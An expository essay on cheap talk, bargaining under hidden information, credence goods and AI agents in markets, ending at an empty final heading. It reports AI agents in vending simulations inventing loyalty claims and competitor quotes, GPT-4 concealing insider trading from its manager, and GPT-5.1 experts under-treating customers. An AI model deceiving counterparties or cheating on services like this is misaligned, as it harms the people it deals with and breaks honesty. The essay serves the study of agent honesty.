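Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that cost nothing to send, that the receiver can't check and that bind nobody. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) works out how much such messages can convey.

Suppose a shop's agent tells a supplier's agent how many chairs the shop will need next month, and the supplier then decides how many to set aside. The need is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and only the shop knows it. The supplier wants to set aside exactly the number needed, but the shop wants 10 more, as a cushion at the supplier's expense.

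If the supplier believed the shop's number, the shop's agent would add 10. A supplier that expected this would subtract 10, so the agent would add 20, and so on. The supplier therefore can't trust an exact number, but it can trust a vaguer message. Suppose the agent says "low" when the need is below 30 and "high" when it is above, and the supplier sets aside the middle of the range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". A shop that needs exactly 30 would like 40, which is 25 away from both, so it doesn't care which word its agent uses. A shop that needs fewer than 30 does better with 15, and one that needs more does better with 65, so neither gains by lying.

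The supplier can learn less from the shop's messages when their interests differ more. If the shop wanted only 1 extra chair, it could credibly report seven different grades of need. With 5 extra chairs it could report three, and with 25 or more the supplier could learn nothing from its messages.

When people haggle over a price, a claim like "she can't go above 40" carries almost no information, because every buyer wants Karl's agent to think her limit is low. *Cheap Talk Can Matter in Bargaining* (Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons, 1989) showed that it carries a little, because both sides want to avoid losing a sale that would benefit them. A buyer who pretends to be barely interested may find that the seller has left, and that risk matters most to the buyers with the most to gain.

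People don't follow this theory exactly. *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-Yi Wang, 2006) found that in laboratory versions of the game, senders revealed more of the truth, and receivers trusted them more, than the theory predicts.

### What shading the truth costs

Offers are more informative than talk because they commit the person who makes them, but people still use them to misreport their limits. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a simple case in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). It uses the same midpoint rule as the sealed-price sale of Karl's chair, but here neither side knows the other's limit. The buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c* are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, where 1 can stand for 100 dollars.

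Honest prices are not an equilibrium. The buyer pays the midpoint, so every dollar she takes off her bid saves her 50 cents whenever the sale still goes through. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson are best known for,

buyer's bid = 2*v*/3 + 1/12

seller's ask = 2*c*/3 + 1/4

Ruth would pay up to 70 dollars for the chair but bids 55. Karl would accept as little as 30 but asks for 45. The chair sells for 50, the same price as if both had been honest.

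Ruth's best bid is 55 dollars. Sellers who follow the formula ask for between 25 and about 92 dollars, so raising her bid to 56 would make a sale about 1.5 percentage points more likely. Each extra sale would be worth about 15 dollars to her, for an average gain of 22.5 cents. But she would also pay 50 cents more in the 45% of cases where 55 was enough, which costs her an average of 22.5 cents and cancels the gain. Bidding her true value of 70 dollars would cut her expected gain from about 10.10 dollars to 7.60.

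The damage shows up in other sales. The bid reaches the ask only if

2*v*/3 + 1/12 ≥ 2*c*/3 + 1/4, which simplifies to *v* − *c* ≥ 1/4

So nothing sells unless the surplus is at least 25 dollars. A buyer with a limit of 50 dollars would bid 41.67 for Karl's chair, which is below his asking price of 45. They would not trade, even though the chair is worth 20 dollars more to her than to him.

Across all possible pairs, honest prices would produce an average surplus of 1/6, or 16.67 dollars, counting pairs with nothing to gain as zero. To find the equilibrium figure, write *d* for *v* − *c*. Larger gaps are rarer, with density 1 − *d*, and only those above 1/4 lead to a sale:

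∫ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d*, from 1/4 to 1, = 9/64

That is $14.06, or about 84% of what was possible. Only 56% of the worthwhile sales go through, but those that don't are the least valuable.

Agents that always report honestly would recover the rest of the loss if everyone used them, but each principal would then have a reason to switch to an agent that misreports. Suppose all sellers ask for exactly their cost. Ruth's expected gain is 12.25 dollars if her agent honestly bids 70 dollars, and 16.33 dollars, a third more, if it bids 46.67.

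### Rules that make honesty pay

Perhaps a different rule would do better than splitting the difference. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no rule can recover everything. Their theorem concerns one buyer, one seller and one indivisible item. Each side knows only its own limit, the two limits are statistically independent, each can fall anywhere in its range, and the ranges overlap. Both sides care only about their average gain in money. Under these conditions, no mechanism can have all of the following properties in equilibrium:

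- every sale with a positive surplus goes through
- each side, knowing its own limit, expects to do at least as well by taking part as by staying away
- nobody outside the trade has to put in money

With limits spread evenly as above, 84% is the most that any rule can achieve without outside money.

The last condition is the expensive one. Suppose Ruth paid whatever cost Karl reported, and Karl received whatever value Ruth reported. Neither person's report would affect their own price, so both could safely tell the truth. Ruth would pay 30 and Karl would receive 70, so someone else would have to pay the remaining 40.

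The theorem doesn't apply to every market. If all the buyers valued the chair above 60 and all the sellers valued it below 40, a fixed price of 50 would let every sale happen. The loss also shrinks quickly as more buyers and sellers join, because each trader's report then has little effect on the price. Agents that search widely could reduce the loss by bringing more buyers and sellers together.

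When several buyers compete for one item and the seller's cost isn't in question, a simple rule makes honesty the best policy. In the second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), each buyer submits a sealed bid and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Here is what Ruth gains from three possible bids, depending on the best bid against her:

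| Best rival bid | Ruth bids 50 | Ruth bids 70 (honest) | Ruth bids 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 55 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Her bid determines whether she wins, but the rival's bid sets the price she pays. Bidding less than the chair is worth to her can't lower that price, but it can lose her the chair. Bidding more only adds the risk of winning it at a loss. So she can bid what it is worth to her without guessing what anyone else will do, which makes this an easy rule for an agent to follow.

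But a buyer can safely bid her true value only if the seller doesn't exploit it. A dishonest auctioneer who sees Ruth's bid of 70 could enter a fake bid of 69 under another name to raise the price she pays. And if the seller remembers her bid, he can set next week's minimum price at 70, so a buyer who expects to return has a reason to hide her true value.

According to the revelation principle, any equilibrium of any mechanism, even one full of misreporting, can be matched by another mechanism that gives the same results and has an equilibrium in which participants report their private information honestly. The proof builds the misreporting into the new mechanism. For the sale of the chair, this amounts to hiring a broker who does the shading. Ruth reports 70 and the broker bids 55 for her. Karl reports 30 and the broker asks 45 for him. Ruth has no reason to lie to the broker, because that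 would change her bid from 55, which is already her best bid.

The principle lets economists study only mechanisms in which participants report honestly, without overlooking any outcome that misreporting could produce. Even with honest reports, the broker still loses every sale with a surplus below 25. The principle assumes that participants trust the broker to follow its rule and can work out that honesty is in their interest.

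### Drivers who can read the rules

AI agents may be good at that last part. Wang and Fielbaum (2026), in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, tested what happens when agents can read a platform's rules. An EU directive on platform work, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, requires ride-hailing platforms to tell drivers the main parameters behind automated decisions. Drivers could give that disclosure to an AI agent.

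The simulated platform raises fares in zones where it counts too few free drivers. Under the stated rules of a small version with ten drivers, a driver who rejects a passenger drops out of the count, so the zone's next fare can be higher. A free driver can therefore misreport through conduct, by acting as if unavailable to raise the price. According to earlier research that Wang and Fielbaum cite, human drivers have similarly logged off together to trigger higher fares.

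Wang and Fielbaum gave each driver an agent told to maximise that driver's net income. The small version of the experiment used Claude Haiku 5.5 and Jev, a cheap model that picks from a list of options. A simulation of Manhattan used Jev for all 500 drivers. Both models correctly answered every question about the rules, including whether rejections raise or lower fares, but they almost never rejected a passenger. In Manhattan, the fleet rejected about 50 requests a day in total when the rules were hidden and hardly any when they were disclosed.

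The agents may have passed up a profit for reasons other than honesty. A driver who rejects a passenger loses a fare for certain, while every driver in the zone benefits if the next fare goes up. The agents had no memory between decisions, and they couldn't log off or make agreements with one another. The platform also never asked for private information, such as a driver's costs, so they had little to lie about.

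Disclosing the rules reduced a milder form of holding out. The platform also pays drivers to move to zones that need them. Under a policy that sends drivers wherever the platform has just lost passengers, agents that didn't know the rules accepted only 22% of these offers, at an average of $7.60. Agents that had read the rules accepted 75%, at an average of $5.90. Disclosure lowered the platform's profit by 3.7%, because without the rules drivers had declined the offers and often gone to the same places unpaid. Under a policy based on demand forecasts, disclosure also led drivers to accept far more offers, but profit barely changed.

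Wang and Fielbaum summarise *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* by Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), which tested rules that ask agents for private information but, as in the second-price auction, give them nothing to gain by misreporting it. The agents mostly told the truth but misreported more as the rules became more complex. Since they could not gain by it, the misreporting looks more like confusion than strategy.

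### False statements in the vending simulations

Andon Labs' vending simulations give agents much more room to lie. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial. Each model's headline score is its average over five runs.

According to the website Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 got a 40% discount from one supplier by claiming to be a loyal customer that ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier. It had bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order after the claim. It also cited competing quotes of 50 to 80 cents for chips, which appeared nowhere in the simulation's data.

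A lie like this can cost a supplier most of its profit on an order. Suppose the goods cost the supplier 50 cents each and normally sell for a dollar, so an order of 500 earns 250 dollars. At 60 cents, an order earns only 50 dollars, but the twelve monthly orders the customer promises would earn 600, so the discount looks worthwhile. If the customer orders once and leaves, the supplier earns 200 dollars less than it would have at the normal price.

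The loyalty claim meets most of the tests for a strategic falsehood. The agent's own purchases contradicted it, and it could have helped the agent get a lower price. But there is no comparison with negotiations in which the agent had nothing to gain by lying.

Later models made similar claims. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had behaved in much the same way. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 also made up competitors' quotes.

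The evidence that agents misled customers is weaker. In its end-of-year reflection, Opus 4.6 listed refunds it had not paid as a saving of hundreds of dollars. Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in six runs of Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several models compete. Refusing a refund may be unfair, but it is not a false statement unless the agent said it would pay. Broken promises are also difficult to judge. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with competitors, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. An agent that broke a truce misrepresented its plans only if it already intended to break the truce when it agreed.

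Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found no deceptive behaviour in Opus 4.8. The model also made much less money than Opus 4.7, which talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. This doesn't show that honesty lowered its earnings, because Opus 4.8 also had problems unrelated to honesty. It often left its machine mostly empty, and it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did.

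The lies worked partly because the simulated suppliers believed them. Cheap-talk theory suggests that suppliers wouldn't keep believing them. If every buyer's agent claimed to have a lower quote, suppliers would learn to ignore the claim, and honest agents would lose the trust they relied on and have to forward their quotes as proof.

These reports also consist largely of striking examples, and they don't give the share of negotiations that contained a lie. The negotiations were simulated, so no real supplier lost money. A model that treats the simulation as a game may lie more freely than it would in a real shop.

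### Told to lie, or told to win

Karl might order his agent to say falsely that it has another buyer. The lie is then Karl's, and the agent only delivers it. If he asks only for a good price and the agent invents the buyer, the lie is unprompted. Many real instructions fall between these two cases.

BusinessDay reports that the prompt for Opus 4.6 told it to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance after a year. That instruction doesn't mention lying, but a human employee might well take it as permission to lie. The notes page *Andon Labs* quotes the Arena prompt for Mythos Preview as telling the agent that it was competing with others at the same location, and describes the prompt as threatening the less profitable ones with shutdown. The prompt excerpt that Anthropic published for its real shop in 2025 told the agent to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its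 balance fell below zero. That agent gave out discounts and free snacks and lost money, but it was an older model dealing with real people, so the milder wording may not be the reason.

The wording can't fully explain the lies, since Andon Labs found none when Opus 4.8 ran the same kind of business. Separating the effects of prompt and model would require each model to run the same business under three prompts, one with a plain goal, one with "whatever it takes", and one with an explicit ban on false statements.

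In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put under Pressure* (2023), Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn compared how GPT-4, now an old model, behaved under different instructions. GPT-4 played a stock trader under pressure to perform. It traded on an insider tip and then usually hid the real reason from its manager, although nobody had told it to deceive. Instructions discouraging such trades made them less common but didn't stop them entirely. If current shopping agents behave similarly, telling them in the prompt to be honest will help but won't be enough.

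### Who answers for a false statement

The best-known ruling on a false statement by an automated system doesn't involve strategic misreporting. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could book at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page that the chatbot linked to, didn't allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

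In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told him. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of it against another.

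Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, so he had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it carelessly, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. None of these requirements depends on why the chatbot made the statement. A firm could therefore be liable on the same ground whether its agent invents a rival buyer to raise the price or makes a mistake.

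Fraud is harder to prove, because it generally requires someone who knew that the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. If Karl never read the messages, it is unclear who that would be. The case against him would be stronger if he had seen his agent invent buyers before and kept using it.

The firm that built a model may escape liability even when the model's output is false. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in Georgia dismissed a radio host's defamation claim over a ChatGPT answer that wrongly said he had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it, and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. Air Canada's customer was relying on the airline for information about its own fares, which is a much stronger basis for a claim. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or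 used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts, and the person who relied on the false statement was human. If Karl's agent tells Ruth's that another buyer has offered 60 dollars, a court would have to decide whether software could reasonably rely on that statement. Ruth would also have to find out that the offer never existed. The agents' messages would help, since Karl's side would have no record of the other buyer, but few people would check them over a loss of 11 dollars. A public authority is better placed to act when many buyers each lose a little. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a business for deceiving consumers without proving that it meant to.

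## Hidden quality and services the buyer cannot check

Karl can also profit without saying anything false, by leaving the sinking seat out of his listing. Whether Ruth can protect herself depends on when she could find out about the defect.

In *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), Phillip Nelson separated qualities that a buyer can check before paying, such as the chair's colour, from those that only show in use, such as the sinking seat. Economists call a product a search good when the first kind matters most and an experience good when the second does. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, which are goods and services that the buyer can't judge even after using them. If a repairer replaces the chair's gas cylinder and the seat stops sinking, Ruth still doesn't know whether tightening a bolt would have been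 enough.

Buying through an agent shifts these boundaries a little. Software can compare the measurements of a thousand chairs, so a buyer can check more qualities in advance. But Ruth, not her agent, uses the chair. Unless she tells the agent how the purchase turned out, it learns nothing from her experience and may well buy from Karl again.

Sellers can hide effort as well as quality. Karl's chair already sinks when he lists it, so an inspection before the sale would reveal the defect. A repairer who agrees to a price and then skips half the job is hiding effort, and an inspection before the contract can't reveal this because it hasn't happened yet. Economists call the problem caused by hidden quality adverse selection and the problem caused by hidden effort moral hazard.

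### How hidden quality can empty a market

George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) that hidden quality can stop trade altogether, even when every sale would benefit both sides. Suppose the quality *q* of used chairs is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a chair at *q* hundred dollars and a buyer values it at 1.5*q* hundred dollars. Owners know their own chair's quality, but buyers know only the overall spread.

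Since buyers can't tell the chairs apart, all chairs sell at one price, *p*. Owners whose chairs are worth more than *p* to them keep them. The chairs on sale therefore range from 0 to *p*, with an average quality of *p*/2, and to a buyer the average one is worth

1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p*

At any price up to 2, a buyer expects to lose a quarter of what she pays. Above 2, every chair is for sale, but the average chair is worth only 1.5 to her. No chairs are sold, so buyers and sellers miss out on an average surplus of 50 dollars per chair.

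The market collapses in steps. Buyers might start by offering 150 dollars, which is what the average chair is worth to them. Owners of the best quarter of the chairs then withdraw, so the average chair still on sale is worth only 112.50 dollars to a buyer. If buyers offer that, more owners withdraw, and each round lowers the price by another quarter.

Trade returns if a marketplace keeps out the worst chairs. Suppose it rejects every chair with a quality below *m*. The chairs on sale at price *p* then average (*m* + *p*)/2, and buyers are willing to pay *p* if

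0.75(*m* + *p*) ≥ *p*, which simplifies to *p* ≤ 3*m*

If *m* is 0.5, the price can reach 150 dollars, and chairs worth between 50 and 150 dollars to their owners sell. If *m* is 2/3, the price can reach 200 dollars and every remaining chair sells. Rejecting the worst third is therefore enough for the other two-thirds to sell. The inspector only has to recognise bad chairs, which is easier than grading good ones.

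The collapse also depends on buyers inferring quality from price. If buyers' agents believe sellers' claims of "good condition", they keep buying, so the market survives but their principals overpay.

### Three ways to cheat on a repair

Suppose Ruth's chair sinks either because a bolt is loose or because the gas cylinder has worn out, and only the repairer can tell which. He can cheat her in three ways:

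- Under-treatment: the cylinder has worn out, but he only tightens the bolt, so the seat keeps sinking.
- Over-treatment: the bolt is loose, but he replaces a perfectly good cylinder.
- Overcharging: he tightens the bolt and bills her for a cylinder.

Ruth will notice only under-treatment, because in the other two cases the chair works. Overcharging only moves money from her to the repairer, while over-treatment also wastes a cylinder.

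Human experts overcharge more when someone else pays. In an Austrian field experiment, Rudolf Kerschbamer, Daniel Neururer and Matthias Sutter (2016) found that computer repair bills were more than 80% higher when the customer mentioned that an insurer would cover them. A shopping agent that hires a repairer is also spending someone else's money.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tests how AI agents behave on both sides of a market where buyers cannot check the service they receive. Each market has four experts and four consumers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. A consumer's problem is equally likely to be big or small, and the expert always diagnoses it correctly. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while the expensive one costs 6 and solves both. A solved problem is worth 10 to the consumer, who pays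 even if the treatment fails. Experts post a price for each treatment, and consumers either choose an expert or stay out and earn 1.6. If everyone traded honestly, the average treatment would cost 4 and create a surplus of 6, or 24 per round for the whole market.

Erlei and Meub compared three sets of rules. In the free market, experts could give either treatment and charge either price. Under verifiability, they had to charge for the treatment they gave, which prevents overcharging. Under liability, they had to solve the problem, which prevents under-treatment. Erlei and Meub also used four versions of the experts' prompt. One set no objective, and the others told the expert to maximise its own payoff, to maximise its joint payoff with the consumer, or to care only about fairness between the two. They ran 50 single-round markets for each of the 12 combinations of rules and prompt. They then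 ran 15 markets of 16 rounds for each combination without liability, both with and without the chance to recognise an expert from an earlier round.

In theory, a selfish expert in the free market always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. A consumer who expects this has an even chance of gaining 10, so she buys only if the higher price is 3 or less. Competition should push that price down to 3. Everyone then trades, but big problems go unsolved and total income is 12, half of what honest treatment would produce.

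### Prices that should signal honesty

Under verifiability, consumers can tell from prices whether an expert gains by cheating. Suppose an expert charges 3 for the cheap treatment, which costs it 2 to provide, and 7 for the expensive one, which costs it 6. It earns 1 from either treatment, so it gains nothing by giving the wrong one. If experts are honest whenever they gain nothing by cheating, the problem always gets solved at an average price of 5, and the consumer gains 5. She can check the expert's incentives by subtracting the costs from the prices, without having to trust the expert or understand the treatment.

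At prices of 4 and 7, the expert earns 2 from the cheap treatment and 1 from the expensive one. A selfish expert will therefore always give the cheap one, which leaves the consumer with an average of 5 − 4 = 1. She should stay out, since that gives her 1.6. An expert with unequal markups should therefore lose its customers, and competition should bring all experts to prices of 3 and 7, where the markups are equal.

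GPT-5.1 consumers did the opposite in the single-round markets. The table compares the theoretical prices with the average prices that two groups of experts set:

| Prices | Expert's markups | Consumer's gain in theory | Who bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 (theory) | 1 and 1 | 5 | everyone, in theory |
| 5 and 9 (own-payoff experts) | 3 and 3 | 3 | nobody |
| 4 and 7 (experts with no objective) | 2 and 1 | 1 | everyone |

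The consumers seem to have looked at the prices and ignored the markups. They were lucky to avoid the experts charging 5 and 9, who planned to cheat widely even though it would have earned them nothing extra. A consumer who always got the cheap treatment from such an expert would have gained 5 − 5 = 0. Equal markups signal honesty only if experts don't cheat without a reason.

In the single-round free market, hardly anyone traded. Three of the four groups of experts charged an average of 7 or 8 for the expensive treatment, and consumers sensibly bought nothing from them. Only the experts maximising joint payoff attracted consumers, with average prices of 2 and 6. Under liability, every consumer entered the market whatever the experts' objective, but most paid more than the predicted 5. At the typical price of 8, a consumer gains 2 and an expert who always picks the cheapest treatment that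 works gains 4 on average.

### Sixteen rounds, and a comparison with people

Over repeated rounds, experts lowered their prices and most consumers started buying, but the cheating continued. Experts given no objective, or told to maximise their own payoff, under-treated between 87% and 100% of big problems. Experts told to be fair under-treated at most 5%, and those told to maximise joint payoff at most 13%.

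Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter ran nearly the same market with people in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), which allows a comparison. This table shows a consumer's average gain per round. Staying out of the market gave a consumer 1.60. "Recognisable" means that consumers could identify experts they had used before.

| Rules | People | AI, no objective | AI, own payoff | AI, fairness | AI, joint payoff |
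|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free market, anonymous experts | 1.21 | 1.61 | 2.50 | 5.55 | 6.23 |
| Free market, recognisable experts | 0.94 | 2.87 | 0.87 | 4.42 | 6.42 |
| Verifiability, anonymous experts | 2.18 | 1.33 | 1.93 | 4.04 | 5.56 |
| Verifiability, recognisable experts | 2.59 | 2.91 | 2.29 | 4.10 | 4.94 |

Among people, verifiability reduced under-treatment from 73% to 53% of big problems when experts were anonymous, and raised total income from 14.28 to 16.56 per round. Among AI agents with no objective, total income fell from 14.60 to 8.04 per round. The AI experts kept cheating, and the AI consumers didn't use the signal that verifiability gave them.

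Letting consumers recognise experts had no consistent effect among AI agents. It raised consumers' gains when experts had no objective, but cut them by almost two-thirds when experts maximised their own payoff. In the second case, consumers averaged 0.87 a round and kept buying, though they would have done better to stay out. They could see when a problem remained unsolved, but all four experts in a market used the same model and had the same objective, so a consumer who left one cheat could only go to another. A market with some honest experts would be a fairer test of whether AI consumers can learn whom to trust.

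The last column of the table shows large gains for consumers, but two of its figures exceed the entire surplus of 6 per treatment because the experts were selling below cost. No real firm could keep that up. These experts made a small profit when consumers could verify treatments. Fair-minded experts were more sustainable when consumers could recognise them or verify treatments, but they over-treated between 25% and 39% of small problems.

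AI consumers also concentrated on the cheapest expert. An AI expert with any customers usually had about three of the four consumers, compared with about one and a half for a human expert. Prices were mostly lower than in human markets, so AI consumers sometimes did better than human ones even though experts cheated them more often.

The total incomes of the two groups are not directly comparable. Human experts also received 1.60 when they had no customers, while AI experts received nothing, so a round without trade would give the human group a total of 12.80 and the AI group 6.40. It is safer to compare how each group responded to a change in the rules.

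All the AI results come from one model, which OpenAI has since replaced. The prompt may also have encouraged cheating, because in the markets without liability it stated that there was no legal obligation to solve the consumer's problem. Still, one sentence about the objective affected honesty much more than verifiability or reputation did. A consumer in a real market can't read the instructions that the expert's owner wrote.

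### When the service is an AI model

AI agents are themselves customers of expert services. Every time Ruth's agent reads a listing or writes a message, someone pays a provider to run a language model. Providers usually charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word, and the rate depends on the model. The buyer sees the text and the bill but can't see which model wrote the text.

AI providers can cheat in all three ways. A provider can sell an expensive model and secretly run a cheap one. This is overcharging if the cheap model answers correctly, and under-treatment if it fails where the expensive one would have succeeded. A provider can also overcharge by reporting more tokens than the model produced, or over-treat by making the model produce text that the task didn't need.

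Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found signs of model substitution among unofficial resellers. They identified 17 services that offered access to well-known models without disclosing where they got it, and found the services' addresses in the code behind 187 research papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. The researchers bought access to eight models from each of three services and compared the answers with those from the official versions. They used a fingerprinting tool, which guesses a model's identity from its answers to selected questions.

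In 11 of the 24 cases, the fingerprint pointed to a different model from the one advertised. Two services claimed to sell GPT-5, but what they sold resembled GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model. Another claimed to sell GPT-4o-mini, but what it sold resembled Qwen2.5-7B. On a set of hard science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scores 42.9% and the real GPT-4o-mini scores 44.6%, so a buyer who tried a few of those questions would not notice the difference. The gap is wider on competition mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B scores 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini scores 14.4%.

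Four of the 11 mismatches don't look like cost-cutting, because the fingerprint matched a larger or newer model from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. The most striking fall in quality was in Google's Gemini-2.5-flash, which answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly through the official service but about 37% through each of three resellers, even though all three resellers' versions had the right fingerprint. Something other than the model's identity must have changed, perhaps its settings. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that a fingerprint proves which model is running, or that the resellers meant to deceive anyone.

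Subtler substitutions are much harder to detect. A provider can compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell compressed models from the originals by their text, and the classifiers did no better than chance. The compressed models also scored about as well on most benchmarks, so the buyer may lose little quality, though she is still paying for a model she didn't get.

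A provider can also substitute a cheaper model for only some of the requests. Suppose an answer costs it 10 cents with the advertised model and 1 cent with the substitute. Replacing one answer in ten then saves it 9% of its costs. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes such small shares as the hard case that matters most economically. In one test by Cai and colleagues, a compressed copy of the model was practically undetectable when it answered a fifth of the requests.

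Checking whether a provider has completely replaced a model can now cost almost nothing. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly give a model the same simple tasks, such as picking a number from a list. Some answers come up more often than others, in a pattern that differs between models. With 250 requests, costing between 0.3 and 4.8 cents in total, the method detected most substitutions among 16 models. Ruth's agent could afford to run this check before signing up with a provider.

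A failed check is weaker evidence of cheating than it may seem. Miao and colleagues found that changing a setting or adding a hidden instruction can alter a genuine model's answers enough to make it fail. Even without that problem, a test at the usual 5% level flags one honest provider in 20. If 50 out of 1,000 providers cheat, the test will flag about 48 honest providers and at most 50 cheats.

### Paying for tokens nobody can count

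A provider can overcharge for an answer without changing its text, by reporting more tokens than the model used. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, give the example of a model that answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider can report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word.

Competition may make overreporting of tokens worse. Suppose an honest provider charges 10 dollars per million tokens. A rival that uses the same number of tokens advertises 8 dollars but reports 25% more than it used. Both earn the same amount from each answer, but the rival looks 20% cheaper and takes the customers. Buyers can compare prices but not what they get for them, so they drive out the honest seller, as in Akerlof's market for used cars.

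As a safeguard, providers could be required to publish how likely the model was to produce each token, so that buyers could challenge an implausible split of the text into tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues show that finding the most profitable split that still looks plausible is computationally hard in general, but a simple shortcut let a provider overcharge by up to 11.2% when a small Llama model's word choice was only loosely restricted. With tighter limits, the overcharge fell to 1.8% and then to 0.28%. These figures measure the opportunity for fraud and don't show that any real provider is using it.

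Charging by the character removes the provider's incentive to overstate the number of tokens, because "Damascus" has eight letters however the provider splits it. Among pricing schemes that add up a price for each token, only those based on the characters in the text remove this incentive. The provider's costs still depend on tokens, so its profit varies from answer to answer, but it can set the price per character to keep its average margin the same.

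Charging by the character instead of the token works only for text the buyer can see. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps, and most large providers bill for these but show only a summary, so the buyer can't count either the characters or the tokens. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of a single request with 2,624 reasoning tokens. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) points out that a provider can also pad the reasoning with repetition or instruct the model to think for longer than necessary. Even publishing the full reasoning wouldn't stop this, because the model would have generated every token in the reported count.

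Several groups have proposed outside auditors. In *CoIn* (2025), a trusted third party checks the number of hidden tokens and whether they are relevant to the answer, without the provider having to show them to the user. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a statistical test that gathers evidence one request at a time. But *Token Inflation* (2026) reports that dishonest providers could defeat several published audits, and argues that reliable counts need tamper-resistant hardware.

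### Disclosure

If sellers can prove quality for free, the lemons problem may disappear. The owner of the best chair proves how good it is, because otherwise buyers will assume it is average. The remaining chairs are then worse on average, so the owner of the next best one has the same reason to prove its quality, and so on down to the worst. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. The argument requires buyers to treat missing proof as a sign of low quality. The GPT-5.1 consumers drew no conclusions from markups, so they might not draw any from a missing inspection report either.

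For AI services, the proof could come from a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can certify which software and model it is running. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on an Nvidia H100. With 64 simultaneous requests, total output fell by less than 3%, but the first word of each answer took about 16% longer to arrive. The buyer then has to trust the chip maker instead of the provider. The main obstacle is that providers who substitute models have no reason to offer this proof.

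More disclosure can make a market work worse, and much depends on what is disclosed. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) varied how much AI agents knew about each other's values and costs. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, revealing the exact figures instead of only their ranking cut Claude Opus 5.5's total gains from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum, because agents' price demands blocked profitable sales. In a game where two agents swapped goods, the same change raised Claude Sonnet 5's gains from 72.1% to 85.6%. Neither game involved hidden quality, so the results don't count against telling Ruth that the seat sinks, but they suggest that a marketplace should be careful about telling Karl's agent that Ruth's limit is 70.

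### Liability

In Erlei and Meub's single-round markets, liability was the only one of the three sets of rules under which every GPT-5.1 consumer bought. But the experiment enforced liability automatically, by making it impossible for an expert to leave a problem unsolved. A real customer has to notice the failure, prove it and find the seller, which is difficult when the seller is an anonymous reseller that may soon close. Four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified had shut down by the time they wrote up their results.

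Liability for results also does not deter over-treatment or overcharging, because the buyer's problem does get solved. To deter those, someone has to check bills, and the penalty has to be large enough to offset the chance of not being checked. If a repairer gains 40 dollars by billing for a cylinder he didn't fit, and a second repairer inspects one job in 50, the penalty has to exceed 2,000 dollars. For model substitution, a court would also have to decide whether a statistical mismatch is enough evidence, because a harmless change in settings can produce one.

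### Tests the seller cannot foresee

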